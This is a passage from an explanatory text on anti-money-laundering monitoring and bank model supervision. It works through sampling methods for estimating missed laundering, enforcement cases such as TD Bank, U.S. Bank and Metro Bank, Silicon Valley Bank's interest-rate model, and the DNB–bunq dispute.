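Estimating recall from a random sample of the payments that raised no alert is impractical because so few of them are laundering. In the example, 300 of the 998,000 unflagged payments are laundering, or about 1 in 3,300, so a sample of 200 would contain none of them 94% of the time. Validators therefore sample where missed cases are likely to be most common, usually just below the threshold.

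Suppose that 10,000 payments in a year fall just short of triggering an alert. The bank picks 200 of them at random, investigators examine each one as if it had raised an alert, and 6 prove suspicious. That is 3%, so the bank probably missed about 300 in the whole group. The sample is small, so the true number could be quite different. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from $p_L$, the rate at which six or more suspicious payments in the sample would be surprising, to $p_U$, the rate at which six or fewer would be:

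$$\sum_{k=6}^{200}\binom{200}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{200-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{200}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{200-k}=0.025$$

The range is about 1.1% to 6.4%, or roughly 110 to 640 missed payments. A sample of 800 with 24 suspicious payments would narrow it to about 190 to 440. Even if a sample of 200 contained nothing suspicious, the model could still have missed as many as about 180 payments.

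The bank then has to decide whether to lower the threshold. At half an hour per alert, reviewing 10,000 more alerts would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three full-time investigators, and would find about 300 suspicious payments. The bank can compare this 3% rate with the rate just above the threshold. If 4% of the alerts there prove suspicious, payments on either side carry nearly the same risk, and the bank needs another reason for setting the threshold where it did. If the rate there is 30%, the threshold is separating payments fairly well.

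This test covers only payments that came close to an alert. It misses launderers who know the usual thresholds and stay far below them, and it misses payments that no scenario covers. For those cases the bank needs evidence from outside the system, such as referrals by branch staff and inquiries from the police. If branch referrals led to reports on 50 customers last year and the system had independently flagged only 10 of them, it probably catches about a fifth of the laundering that branch staff can see.

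### Payments that never reached the system

Metro Bank, a British bank, switched on an automated monitoring system in June 2016. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the system loaded a payment only if it already held a record of the account. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, an error in the data feed left out the account record, so the system did not load that customer's payments until the record next updated.

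The error affected about 166,000 accounts and 46.5 million transactions worth more than £31.5 billion before anyone found it. Because of this and other faults in the feed, Metro failed to monitor over 60 million transactions worth more than £51 billion between June 2016 and December 2020, about 6% of its transactions by number and 7.6% by value. Leaving out accounts used on the day they were opened also seems risky, since someone who opens an account only to move criminal money has no reason to wait.

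Metro did not check whether the data were complete. Its system put rejected accounts and transactions in folders labelled "Bad Data", which nobody reviewed regularly. The folders also contained internal transfers that needed no monitoring, and these hid how many customer payments had been rejected. Junior staff raised the problem in 2017 and 2018. A steering group agreed in January 2018 to look into it, but someone then removed the decision from the minutes. The group did not discuss it again until April 2019, when staff found the error while testing an upgrade to another system. From December 2020 the bank compared daily counts of the records sent, received and rejected.

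The measured harm was modest for a gap of this size. Metro's later review of the missed transactions led to 153 suspicious activity reports, filed years late, and 43 notices closing accounts. The bank had already filed 1,403 reports on customers in the review, so other controls had evidently flagged many of these customers, though perhaps for different payments. The FCA fined Metro £16.7 million after a 30% discount for settling.

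TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had a far larger gap in its monitoring, and in October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024) reports that 92% of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. The bank had excluded from monitoring most cheques and all domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries wages and bill payments.

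The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, traced the gap's history in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). Bank staff proposed a scenario for domestic ACH payments in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal review in 2017 recorded that the bank did not monitor these payments at all. Later reviews wrongly listed ACH as covered, because the system monitored a small number of international ACH payments and nobody tested the rest. In 2023 the bank also found that about 7% of one month's outgoing international wires had "US" in the country field, so scenarios for high-risk countries would have missed them. Staff thought the fault might be ten years old.

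If an examiner had taken five domestic ACH payments at random from TD's main records and looked for them in the monitoring system, she would almost certainly have found the gap. The system lacked the codes to monitor 98% of domestic ACH payments. Relying on TD's later coverage reviews would have misled her. At Metro, where 6% of payments were missing, tracing 50 random payments would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. These tests take a day or two and don't require the examiner to judge what laundering looks like.

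Metro and TD both saw the extent of their gaps only when changing software. TD's managers learned in 2023 that the replacement system would cover about $220 billion more in transactions each month, a 123% increase, and at least four presentations to executives compared the two systems. The managers still took no steps to reduce the risk until a regulator learned of the gaps. Problems with data are probably common. The law firm Hickman & Rose noted in *Metro Bank* that the FCA had criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC, Santander and Metro within three years, and that faulty data feeds seemed to recur.

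### Scenarios and thresholds that nobody tested

TD started in 2008 with standard scenarios from its supplier and did not consider whether they suited its own products. The Department of Justice found that the bank added no scenarios from 2014 to 2022. FinCEN records a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015, which doesn't quite match, but both agencies describe a system that then went unchanged for years. Staff proposed six scenarios between 2017 and 2021 that were never put into use.

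TD monitored Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, with rules that were unlikely to catch much. It launched Zelle in 2017 and in 2020 added it to scenarios designed for wire transfers. One of these raised an alert when a personal account received at least $10,000 in five business days. Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so a single sender could trigger an alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. TD expected these scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. Its customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions, worth over $75 billion, between 2017 and 2023. In 2021 an employee spotted possible human trafficking, and an analyst who investigated found that many of the accounts used Zelle or similar services. The automated system had flagged none of the activity.

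TD tested its thresholds, but mostly to find changes that would reduce its workload. Early in the period, its staff tuned scenarios to reduce false alarms, using precision, the share of alerts that led to reports. In 2015 validators found the method statistically inadequate, and the bank adopted a new one. In 2017 validators recommended paying attention to "capturing true positives" as well as avoiding false ones. But managers reviewing the list of high-risk countries approved only changes that would not increase false alarms, so staff could remove countries from the list but not add them. An internal audit in 2020 found that half of the scenarios' mandatory reviews had been outstanding for three years.

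The validators seem to have had the expertise for effective challenge but not the standing. TD managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required. According to the Department of Justice, three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, and five employees helped one of them. TD agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case. FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty and said TD had wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

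The HSBC case in Britain involved similar faults, but less detail has been published about it. The FCA fined the bank £63.9 million in 2021 for weaknesses that lasted from March 2010 to March 2018, when HSBC was monitoring hundreds of millions of transactions a month. Until 2014 it did not consider whether its scenarios covered the relevant risks, and after 2016 it did not promptly assess the risks for new scenarios. It also failed to test and update the parameters used to determine whether a transaction looked suspicious, and to check that the data were accurate and complete. The FCA's announcement does not estimate how much laundering the bank missed, and without proper tests of the parameters, HSBC would have had little basis for an estimate. HSBC did not dispute the findings, and in a statement reported by The National (2021) it said it had since invested in technologies that went beyond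 traditional monitoring.

### Alerts capped to fit the staff

U.S. Bank did test below its thresholds, and the results were alarming. It used a commercial monitoring system called Searchspace. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank ran 22 rules, which it called queries, and capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most.

Unlike an ordinary threshold, a cap limits the number of alerts regardless of how much suspicious activity there is. Suppose a rule has a cap of 500 alerts a month. If 600 customers meet the rule in March, the bank drops 100 of them. If laundering rises and 900 meet it in April, the bank drops 400. Banks have limited staff, so a cap could be defensible if tests showed that very little suspicious activity lay beyond it.

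In November 2011, U.S. Bank's staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed below the bank's alert limits had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted more alerts, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012. At the time it had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. One employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts increasingly depended on staffing levels alone.

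Besides capping alerts, the bank suppressed new alerts from its queries for 90 days after an account triggered one, however suspicious the account looked. A limited review in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts from three queries. In June 2013, a review of wire transfers found that the system had flagged over 57,000 customers (possibly with some duplicates) and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100.

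In about 2014 a consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits the year before and judged 26 of them (38%) productive or potentially productive. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 27% and 51%. The bank then reviewed several earlier six-month periods, which produced more than 24,000 alerts and 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of transactions. The reviews of caps and queries produced 1,528 of those reports. Overall there was about one report for every eleven alerts (9%), much lower than the 50% yield in the 2011 tests. A report can cover several alerts, and the reviews included other failings, but the 50% yield probably doesn't hold for everything the bank had suppressed. Even 9% would be high for alerts that a bank had chosen to ignore.

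The bank's validation of Searchspace was also a formality. The OCC found in 2008 that managers had not validated the system, and in 2010 that the person who had since validated it was not independent. The system's manager then wrote the validation reports himself and had a colleague sign that they made sense. He told the colleague that a proper review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that "you are sufficient" until regulators forced the bank to pay for one. In 2018 the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million in a deal with federal prosecutors.

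U.S. Bank was harder to examine because, under its chief compliance officer's instructions, employees generally told regulators about problems only when asked specifically. The officer also removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. An examiner should therefore ask specifically for every below-threshold test from the past five years, including any the bank discontinued, and ask why it discontinued them.

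Avoiding such tests is a poor legal defence, even though they create a record of what a bank knew. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, the government can prove a wilful violation by showing reckless disregard or wilful blindness. TD, which neglected the tests, paid far more than U.S. Bank.

### Alerts that software closed

The most recent of these cases concerns Community Federal Savings Bank, a small New York bank with about $866 million in assets at the end of 2025, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* (2026). It provides US dollar accounts for Wise, a money transfer company, and issues a prepaid card for the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com. The OCC (2026) announced its order against the bank on May 21, about a month after both sides signed it.

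Community Federal's payments business had grown quickly since 2020. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* against the bank, it had not adequately tuned its thresholds to the new risks. It also used an automated system to triage alerts. That system closed a very high percentage of the alerts it received, and faults in its "logic, data, and methodology" caused it to close alerts that should have gone to an investigator. The bank's internal auditor failed to identify the weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering programme.

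The OCC found that the system closed alerts it should have escalated, but it published neither the closure rate nor the number of wrong closures. A high closure rate alone doesn't prove much, because most alerts are false alarms that triage is meant to close. An outside consultant must now review past activity and recommend any reports that the bank should have filed. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no fine. It told American Banker that it had been investing significantly in its systems since mid-2024.

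Triage is easier to test than the original screening because suspicious activity is far more common among alerts than among ordinary payments. Suppose the software closes 4,500 of 5,000 alerts in a month. If investigators re-examine 300 of the closed alerts and would have escalated 9, the software is wrongly closing about 135 alerts a month (roughly 60 to 250 at 95% confidence). A small bank could run this check every quarter.

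### Fixed rules, machine learning and what the cases show

None of these five cases establishes that a machine learning model failed. At least two mainly involved fixed rules, and HSBC's probably did too.

| Bank | Detection method | Would machine learning have avoided the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Metro Bank | Made no difference, because the records never arrived | No |
| TD Bank | Fixed scenarios | Not for the missing payments, but possibly for thresholds that did not suit Zelle |
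| HSBC | Scenarios with adjustable parameters, which usually means fixed rules | Only if the bank had tested the model |
| U.S. Bank | Mainly fixed rules, plus a profiling method that FinCEN does not describe | No, because a bank can cap alerts from a model in the same way |
| Community Federal | The OCC did not specify whether the triage software used machine learning | Unknown |

The enforcement record gives little evidence on whether machine learning is better or worse than rules at finding launderers. It does show that a bank can ruin either kind of system by leaving out data, ignoring new products or limiting alerts to the number its staff can handle.

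Machine learning adds a problem because developers often train the model on past cases, labelling a customer suspicious if the bank filed a report and innocent if it didn't. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's customers were laundering money and the old rules caught 300 of them. Developers would then label the other 700 innocent. A model that learns to find exactly those 300 will show 100% recall when tested on data labelled the same way, although its true recall is 30%. At TD, a model trained this way would have had few examples of laundering through ACH payments or cheques, because the bank had rarely looked for it there.

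Running the old and new systems side by side helps, but the same problem affects the result. Suppose that in one month the old rules find 50 suspicious customers, a new model finds 120, and 40 of them are the same people. The model found 40 of the 50 that the rules found, which suggests a recall of 80%. The standard estimate of the total number of suspicious customers is then

$$\hat N = \frac{50 \times 120}{40} = 150$$

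This assumes that the model is as likely to catch customers the rules missed as those they caught. A model trained on the old rules' cases will be better at finding customers the rules caught, so the true total is probably above 150 and the true recall below 80%. If both systems receive the same incomplete data feed, they will miss the same payments, and comparing the systems can't reveal the missing payments.

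Machine learning also makes some tests easier. A rule gives most payments no result, whereas a model can score every payment, so validators can sample several score ranges instead of only the one just below the threshold. The bank can also investigate a few randomly chosen low-scoring payments every month and add the results to the training data. Lenders do something similar when they approve a few applicants below the cut-off to see how they repay, but the bank's method costs less because it uses only the investigator's time.

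Explanations are as important here as in lending, although the customer never sees them. An investigator who receives a score of 94 with no explanation has to work out what was unusual before she can describe it in a report. GAO found that financial institutions have been more cautious about adopting AI where they need reliability or explainability, and where they are unsure how regulations apply.

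### The 2021 statement and the complaint about validation

For ten years it was unclear how far SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, applied to monitoring systems. The three main US banking agencies addressed this on April 9, 2021, in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (SR 21-8).

The agencies let each bank decide which of its monitoring systems count as models, as they did with other tools. Simple standalone tools that flag transactions on a single factor may fall outside the definition, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. The Federal Reserve described the 2011 guidance as a possible "useful resource" for a bank's own framework, which could be formal or informal. Larson notes in *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* that the guidance is not a set of testing procedures and that banks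 can decide which of its principles are useful.

The agencies issued the statement partly in response to complaints from banks. According to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Regulators Update Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the industry had worried that applying the principles too mechanically could inhibit newer methods such as machine learning. If a bank treats each scenario as a separate model, even a small change of threshold might need documentation, an independent review and a committee's approval, while launderers can change their methods quickly. The process also favors the bank's existing rules, which keep running whether or not anyone has tested them, while a new model has to pass a full validation before it can replace them. The Dutch online bank bunq took its dispute with its supervisor over modern monitoring methods to court.

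The agencies mainly responded by offering banks flexibility, but they kept the core tests, telling banks to review thresholds periodically and to have someone independent validate a monitoring system's method and effectiveness. In the Mondaq version of the commentary, Larson argued that a regulator could easily find that a bank had broken the law by using an automated system without those checks, because the law itself requires monitoring to be reasonably designed.

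The enforcement cases mostly support the reply. At TD, the delays came from tight budgets, technical trouble and two long freezes on changes while the bank upgraded or replaced its software. At U.S. Bank, the manager avoided an independent validation because of its cost, which was trivial for a bank of that size. In both cases, validation or testing had pointed to the faults. But the cases are a poor sample for judging the complaint, because a bank that dropped a good machine learning tool over a year-long validation would not appear in an enforcement order. Nobody seems to have counted such banks. In the accompanying *Request for Information and Comment* (RegReport, 2021), the agencies invited comments on bank practices and on whether further explanation would make compliance more transparent, effective or efficient. The comment period closed that June (OCC, 2021).

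The best answer to the complaint is probably to test the old and new systems the same way. If the old rules miss 300 suspicious payments in a sample and the new model misses 200, the bank has good reason to switch even if the model's documentation is incomplete. It should finish the documentation, but it doesn't need to keep using the worse system in the meantime.

SR 26-2 replaced the 2021 statement in April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's (2026) covering letter. A bank under a consent order has much less freedom than either document suggests. The OCC's *Consent Order* against TD requires the bank to validate data inputs from all products, identify transactions that its automated system doesn't cover, and monitor those by hand. TD must also test its thresholds periodically, get senior managers' approval for every change, and report the changes to the board. The order refers the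 bank to the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement for more on validation.

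## Getting a bank to fix what an examination finds

A consent order like TD Bank's usually comes after years of milder requests, and most faults never lead to one. An examiner reports a fault, the bank promises to correct it by a certain date, and someone later checks whether the correction works. At each step the examiner can press harder or wait.

### From a finding to a working fix

Suppose an examiner learns that the car loan scorecard predicted 400 defaults where 600 occurred. The bank's validators reported the gap, but the lending department kept using the scorecard for another year. She first has to choose between an observation, which the bank may decline, and a matter requiring attention (MRA), which it must correct. An observation is quicker and avoids an argument, whereas for an MRA she has to convince her superiors as well as the bank.

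She also has to decide what the MRA should cover. In an MRA, OCC examiners set out the concern, its cause, its consequences, the correction they expect and the bank's commitment to make it. If she writes only about the scorecard, the bank can raise the constant in the formula and finish within a week. If she writes about the cause, that nobody could make the lending department act on a bad test result, the correction may take a year but should also improve how the bank handles its other models.

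A deadline often covers only the first stage of the work. In May 2022 the Federal Reserve sent three urgent findings to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed ten months later. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, reports that the bank had 90 days to respond, mainly by assessing the gaps in its own controls. (SVBFG was the bank's parent company.) So the examiner must also decide what a bank should do until it finishes the repair. For the scorecard, she could ask the bank to lower the cut-off or cap the number of loans. Supervisors call such temporary measures compensating controls.

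Checking that a repair worked takes longer than checking that the bank made a change. A full test of the new scorecard takes two years. Suppose the bank predicts a 3% default rate on 5,000 new loans, or 150 defaults, and a fifth of defaults normally come in the first six months. The examiner should then see about 30 defaults by month six, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 19 and 41. If the true rate were 4.5%, there would be about 45 defaults and she would probably notice, but a true rate of 3.5% would produce about 35, which is within the range expected by chance. Closing the MRA after six months means accepting that a smaller error may remain, while keeping it open for two years ties up staff on a fault that the bank may already have fixed.

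If the bank misses its deadline or the repair fails, the agency has stronger measures, and each involves a different choice:

| Measure | What it adds | What the agency has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rating | Higher costs and less freedom for the bank | Whether to judge the bank by its current profits or by weak controls that may cause losses later |
| Private agreement with the board | Directors commit themselves in writing | Whether to send it now or wait for the next examination to add to it |
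| Public order | Legal force, and publicity | Whether the pressure is worth the risk of alarming depositors |
| Fine | Punishment for past conduct | Whether to punish a bank that has since repaired the fault |
| Growth limit | A cap on the harm while repairs continue | What the bank must show before the cap ends |

Growth limits are rare. The Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 and lifted the cap only in June 2025, and the OCC capped TD's American assets in 2024. Their advantage over a fine is that they cost the bank more the longer it delays. A narrower limit, on how much a bank uses a particular model, would also work well. The card approval model that outgrew its risk tier went from about $2 million of mistakes a year to $83 million without any change in its code, and a cap on its share of applications would have prevented most of that increase.

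### Seventeen findings on AI

The one public count of how often AI has led to this process comes from GAO, which reported that the OCC issued 17 MRAs related to AI between October 2019 and May 2025. That is about three a year across the roughly one thousand institutions the OCC supervises. For comparison, the Federal Reserve issued 54 findings on all subjects to Silicon Valley Bank and its parent between 2019 and March 2023.

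Several quantities determine the count:

$$\text{count} = n \times f \times w \times l$$

Here $n$ is the number of AI models examiners looked at, $f$ is the share with a serious fault, $w$ is the share of those faults that examiners wrote up as MRAs, and $l$ is the share of those MRAs that the agency labelled as being about AI. If examiners looked at 2,000 models, found serious faults in 1% and wrote up 85% of the faults, and the agency labelled all the MRAs as being about AI, the count would be 17. It would also be 17 if examiners looked at 170 models, found serious faults in half and wrote up 40% of the faults, and the agency labelled half of the MRAs as being about AI. Banks would be managing AI very well in the first case and badly in the second.

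The OCC's review of seven large banks found many of their practices satisfactory, which is some evidence that banks are sound. But these banks have the most specialist staff, and the OCC responded to the weaknesses it did find with recommendations and no MRAs, which suggests that $w$ is well below one.

Examiners may also look at AI only lightly, because agencies usually review it as one part of a broader examination. Such reviews can be thin even for major risks. Silicon Valley Bank was supervised by the Federal Reserve, not the OCC, but it is an example. While it was classed as a regional bank, a single examiner covered interest rate risk and the investment portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and model risk management as well, in two to three weeks.

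The number of model findings also depends on how supervisors label them. The Federal Reserve listed 31 findings that were open when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Only one has "modeling" in its title, and the agency filed it under governance and controls. At least four others arguably concern models, because they cover the design of a liquidity stress test, the grouping of deposits, the detail of loan ratings and the method for estimating credit losses under stress. A count of model findings at this bank could therefore be one or five. A finding about a faulty data feed into a machine learning model could just as easily appear under data governance.

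Light examination and mild or misplaced labels therefore explain the figure of 17 better than sound banks do. The OCC could settle much of the question by publishing how many AI models its examiners reviewed and how many observations they made, without naming any bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank shows how a serious model fault can go years without appearing in the MRA count. The bank mostly served technology companies, and its parent grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. The faulty model was a conventional one that estimated this risk.

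The model calculated the economic value of equity, which is the present value of the bank's assets minus the present value of what it owes. When rates rise by $\Delta r$, this changes by roughly

$$\Delta E \approx -(D_A A - D_L L)\,\Delta r$$

where $A$ and $L$ are the values of assets and liabilities, and $D_A$ and $D_L$ are their durations, a measure in years of how sensitive each is to interest rates. Take an invented bank with $100 billion of assets at a duration of four years and $90 billion of deposits at two years, which leaves $10 billion of equity. If rates rise by one percentage point, the assets lose $4 billion and the value of the deposits falls by $1.8 billion, so equity falls by $2.2 billion, or 22%. If the bank's limit is 15%, it has breached the limit.

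The bank could sell some long-term securities, or it could change $D_L$, the duration of its deposits. Most of these depositors can leave on any day, so the duration is an estimate of how long they will stay. If the bank raises it from two years to three and keeps the same securities, the same calculation gives a loss of 13%, and the breach disappears.

Silicon Valley Bank did this in April 2022, when it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits. It had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. A consultant's study and some in-house analysis supported the change, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers thought it was poorly founded. The deposits were recent, so the bank had little history for them, and rates were rising quickly, which tends to shorten the time that deposits stay. Between March and July 2022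 the bank also removed the hedges that protected its income against rising rates. It soon breached its long-term limits again. Managers told the board's risk committee about the years of breaches, but there is no evidence that they told the full board.

Supervisors had seen most of this:

| When | What supervisors learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 examination | The bank was over its limit | The examiner proposed an advisory about the lack of escalation |
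| 2021 examination | It was still over the limit and did too little testing of the model | The examiner proposed an observation |
| January 2022 | The bank was discussing a longer deposit duration, which did not match its experience | Recorded no concern |
| April 2022 | The bank's own assessment listed basic weaknesses in how it modelled interest rate risk | Recorded no concern and left the year's plan unchanged |
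| October 2022 | Managers expected interest income to fall, though the model had predicted a rise | Issued an MRA on November 15, calling the simulations unreliable |

They had also discussed a full examination of interest rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to give priority to governance and liquidity. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank.

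An examiner could have exposed the April change just by asking for the model's result under both the old and the new assumption. Asking the bank for every change it had made to a model while that model was over a limit would also have helped. An early MRA on the model might not have saved the bank, but the bank could have received it before July 2022, when it removed the last of those hedges.

Escalation was also slow on subjects where supervisors did issue findings. In November 2021 they issued six on liquidity and considered rating the bank "Deficient-1", the third of four grades on the scale for large banks, for governance and controls. They decided they lacked support for that rating, partly because another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. The Federal Reserve's Washington staff granted a six-month delay. After issuing urgent findings in May 2022, supervisors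 did not recommend an enforcement action, which could have limited the bank's risks until it made the repairs. They lowered the rating in August 2022, and the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) likewise criticised the failure to do so sooner.

Under the Federal Reserve's policy, a rating of Deficient-1 was presumed to lead to an informal enforcement action. Staff spent more than seven months working on a memorandum of understanding with the bank, which is one such action. Several offices had to agree on the text, and they considered whether to wait for the results of further examinations. The bank failed while the memorandum was still a draft. By then 15 of its 31 open findings were more than a year old, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

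### Why supervisors keep waiting

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concluded that supervision had been "too deliberative" and too concerned with gathering more evidence. Staff told the reviewers that, after a shift in policy around 2018, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. No formal policy required this. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a memorandum about information technology, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not support it.

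The agency was reviewing itself, and blaming an earlier leadership's policy was convenient for the current one, so some caution is appropriate. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that the effect of the shift was hard to judge. Other explanations in the review don't depend on who ran the agency. The bank was very profitable, and supervisors let profits offset weak controls. They also gave the bank credit for progress even where it was still well below the required standard.

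Tarullo argues that supervision is prone to such failures whoever is in charge. He notes that the shortcomings at the three sizeable banks that failed in spring 2023 lasted several years, under appointees of both parties. One reason is that agency heads can't easily monitor their examiners, so they standardise the work, which can discourage the independent judgement that supervision exists to provide. Another is that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so an examiner who wants to act against a profitable bank that meets its capital rules has no agreed standard to cite. Tarullo warns against reading too much into three cases, but his reasons apply to any bank.

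Examiners' incentives probably make this worse. If an examiner escalates early and the bank repairs the model, she can't prove that the repair prevented any harm. If she waits, she usually faces no consequences, because most weak banks don't fail.

### DNB and bunq

Supervisors can also push banks too hard, or on the wrong issue. The best public example is the dispute between the Dutch central bank, DNB, and the online bank bunq, because bunq went to court. According to the Dutch technology publication Computable, bunq was the only bank that dared to contradict the supervisor.

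Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose of a new customer's account, and banks usually do this by asking the customer. bunq instead gave each new retail customer a "regular user profile" built with data analysis and AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives the example of a customer aged 18 to 60 with up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. bunq assumed that the customer would fit the profile, checked continuously, and asked questions if the customer stopped fitting it.

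DNB examined bunq in November 2018 and issued a binding instruction in July 2019. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* describes DNB's two main objections. The first was that bunq made an assumption about the customer and learned the account's real purpose only afterwards, from the payments. The second was that bunq couldn't recognise unusual payments if all its retail customers started with the same profile.

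The highest Dutch court for such cases, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, rejected both objections on October 18, 2022. The law requires a bank to know enough to assess the risk a customer poses, but does not prescribe how. A reasoned assumption could be enough, and because the profile was acceptable, so was monitoring against it. DNB had not made clear why bunq had to ask existing business customers further questions, according to the court's summary in Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's bunq wins AML appeal against DNB*.

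bunq did not win everything. The tribunal agreed that it had failed to investigate where some customers' money came from and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, meaning people whose public positions make bribery a particular risk. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds a failure to establish who ultimately owned some customers. The tribunal held that DNB had not sufficiently substantiated a number of its other findings.

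The repairs continued during the lawsuit, and DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), the decision behind a later fine, gives the full sequence. In July 2020 DNB began checking whether bunq had followed the 2019 instruction. In August it imposed two fines, which it reduced after the ruling and a court reduced further in 2023. DNB concluded in June 2021 that bunq had made only partial progress. That December it gave bunq a last chance instead of a new penalty and announced another examination for 2022.

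For that examination, DNB chose 26 customers whom bunq rated high risk. To help pick the 15 private customers, it used an isolation forest, a machine learning method that repeatedly splits customers at random points on random variables and treats those who end up alone after only a few splits as unusual. DNB's staff then made the final choice. The business customers differed too much from one another for this method, so staff picked 11 by hand, based on features such as high turnover and many alerts. When bunq said that its improvements would show only in newer files, DNB added ten recent customers and let bunq choose four of them.

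One of the high-risk customers traded in flowers. Its bunq profile listed expected payments of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. Within months bunq's system had raised many alerts, and the customer told bunq to expect about €1.5 million a month. The customer had earlier said its suppliers were in the Netherlands, Ecuador, Kenya, Israel and Colombia, but its new list of main suppliers was almost entirely Dutch, and its payment records showed no trade with the other four countries. Much of its income came from Russia and Belarus. A bunq analyst decided the documents showed "full transparency from the user" and closed the matter.

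DNB found that bunq's staff often gave no reason, or an unclear one, for dismissing an alert, and usually looked at a single payment without considering the customer as a whole. The system had also missed some payments it should have flagged. In May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million over four files, covering January 2021 to May 2022. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) notes that DNB counted a completed repair programme in the bank's favour.

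bunq objected at length, and DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), which rejected the objection, lists its arguments. It claimed that in a phone call in September 2023 DNB had agreed to take no further action over earlier events, in return for bunq not appealing against the reduced fines. It called the files unrepresentative and said that DNB had gone looking for faults. It also argued that a bank is not a detective agency and that no monitoring system is watertight. bunq took the case to court in November 2025.

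The complaint about the files is partly right, because four files that DNB picked for looking unusual can't show how often bunq's staff made such mistakes. But DNB didn't need a rate to prove that bunq had failed with those four customers, and the law requires the most care with high-risk customers.

### Who has to prove that a new method is inadequate

DNB lost in 2022 where it criticised a method and had more success where it pointed to things bunq had failed to do. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarised the ruling as finding that DNB had not proved that bunq's grouping of similar customers and its use of AI broke the law. Because the law set an aim and left the method open, DNB had to show that bunq's method did not achieve the aim, not just that bunq had skipped a step other banks take.

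It makes sense to put the burden on the supervisor, which could otherwise block any new method by pointing to the old one, even if the old one worked worse. For example, customers can lie on a questionnaire, and their payments may reveal more than their answers.

The argument against requiring the supervisor to prove how much a method misses is that the bank designed the method and holds the data. The supervisor may never be able to prove it, because nobody can observe the laundering that a bank misses. A sensible division would have the bank run the comparison and the supervisor respond to it. For example, bunq could take 500 customers with the regular profile, ask them the questions DNB wanted, and count how many profiles the answers would have changed. DNB would have a weak case if the count was 3, and bunq would have a weak case if it was 80.

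When a bank needs permission to use a model, the burden of proof is on the bank rather than the supervisor. In the ECB's review of capital models, some banks could not support their loss estimates, and the ECB imposed floors without having to prove the estimates wrong.

American MRAs fall in between. They are not binding orders, so examiners have not needed evidence that would hold up in court to issue one, and a bank that disagrees rarely gets a public hearing. Banks have long complained that examiners can put heavy pressure on them with little proof.

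### Confining findings to material financial risk

In 2025 and 2026 the American agencies changed this balance in the banks' favour. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed the rule that limits MRAs to breaches of banking law and to imprudent practices linked to material financial harm, and they adopted it in August 2026. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to put material financial risks first and spend less time on processes and documentation. In November 2025 it also changed its ratings so that a large bank with one Deficient-1 can still count as well managed and no longer faces a presumption of enforcement. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had one Deficient-1 and two satisfactory ratings in August 2022.

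The faults in earlier examples would fare differently under the rule of August 2026:

| Fault | Could an examiner still issue an MRA? |
|---|---|
| A monitoring system never receives 6% of payments | Probably, as a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act |
| A bank lengthens its deposit assumption to get under a limit | Yes, if she can show that rising rates could reasonably be expected to do material harm |
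| A scorecard error costs $800,000 | Perhaps at a small bank, but not at a large one |
| The inventory omits forty models | Only if she can link an omission to material harm or a breach of law |
| A lender has never tested the reasons in its refusal letters | Only if she finds that letters broke the law |

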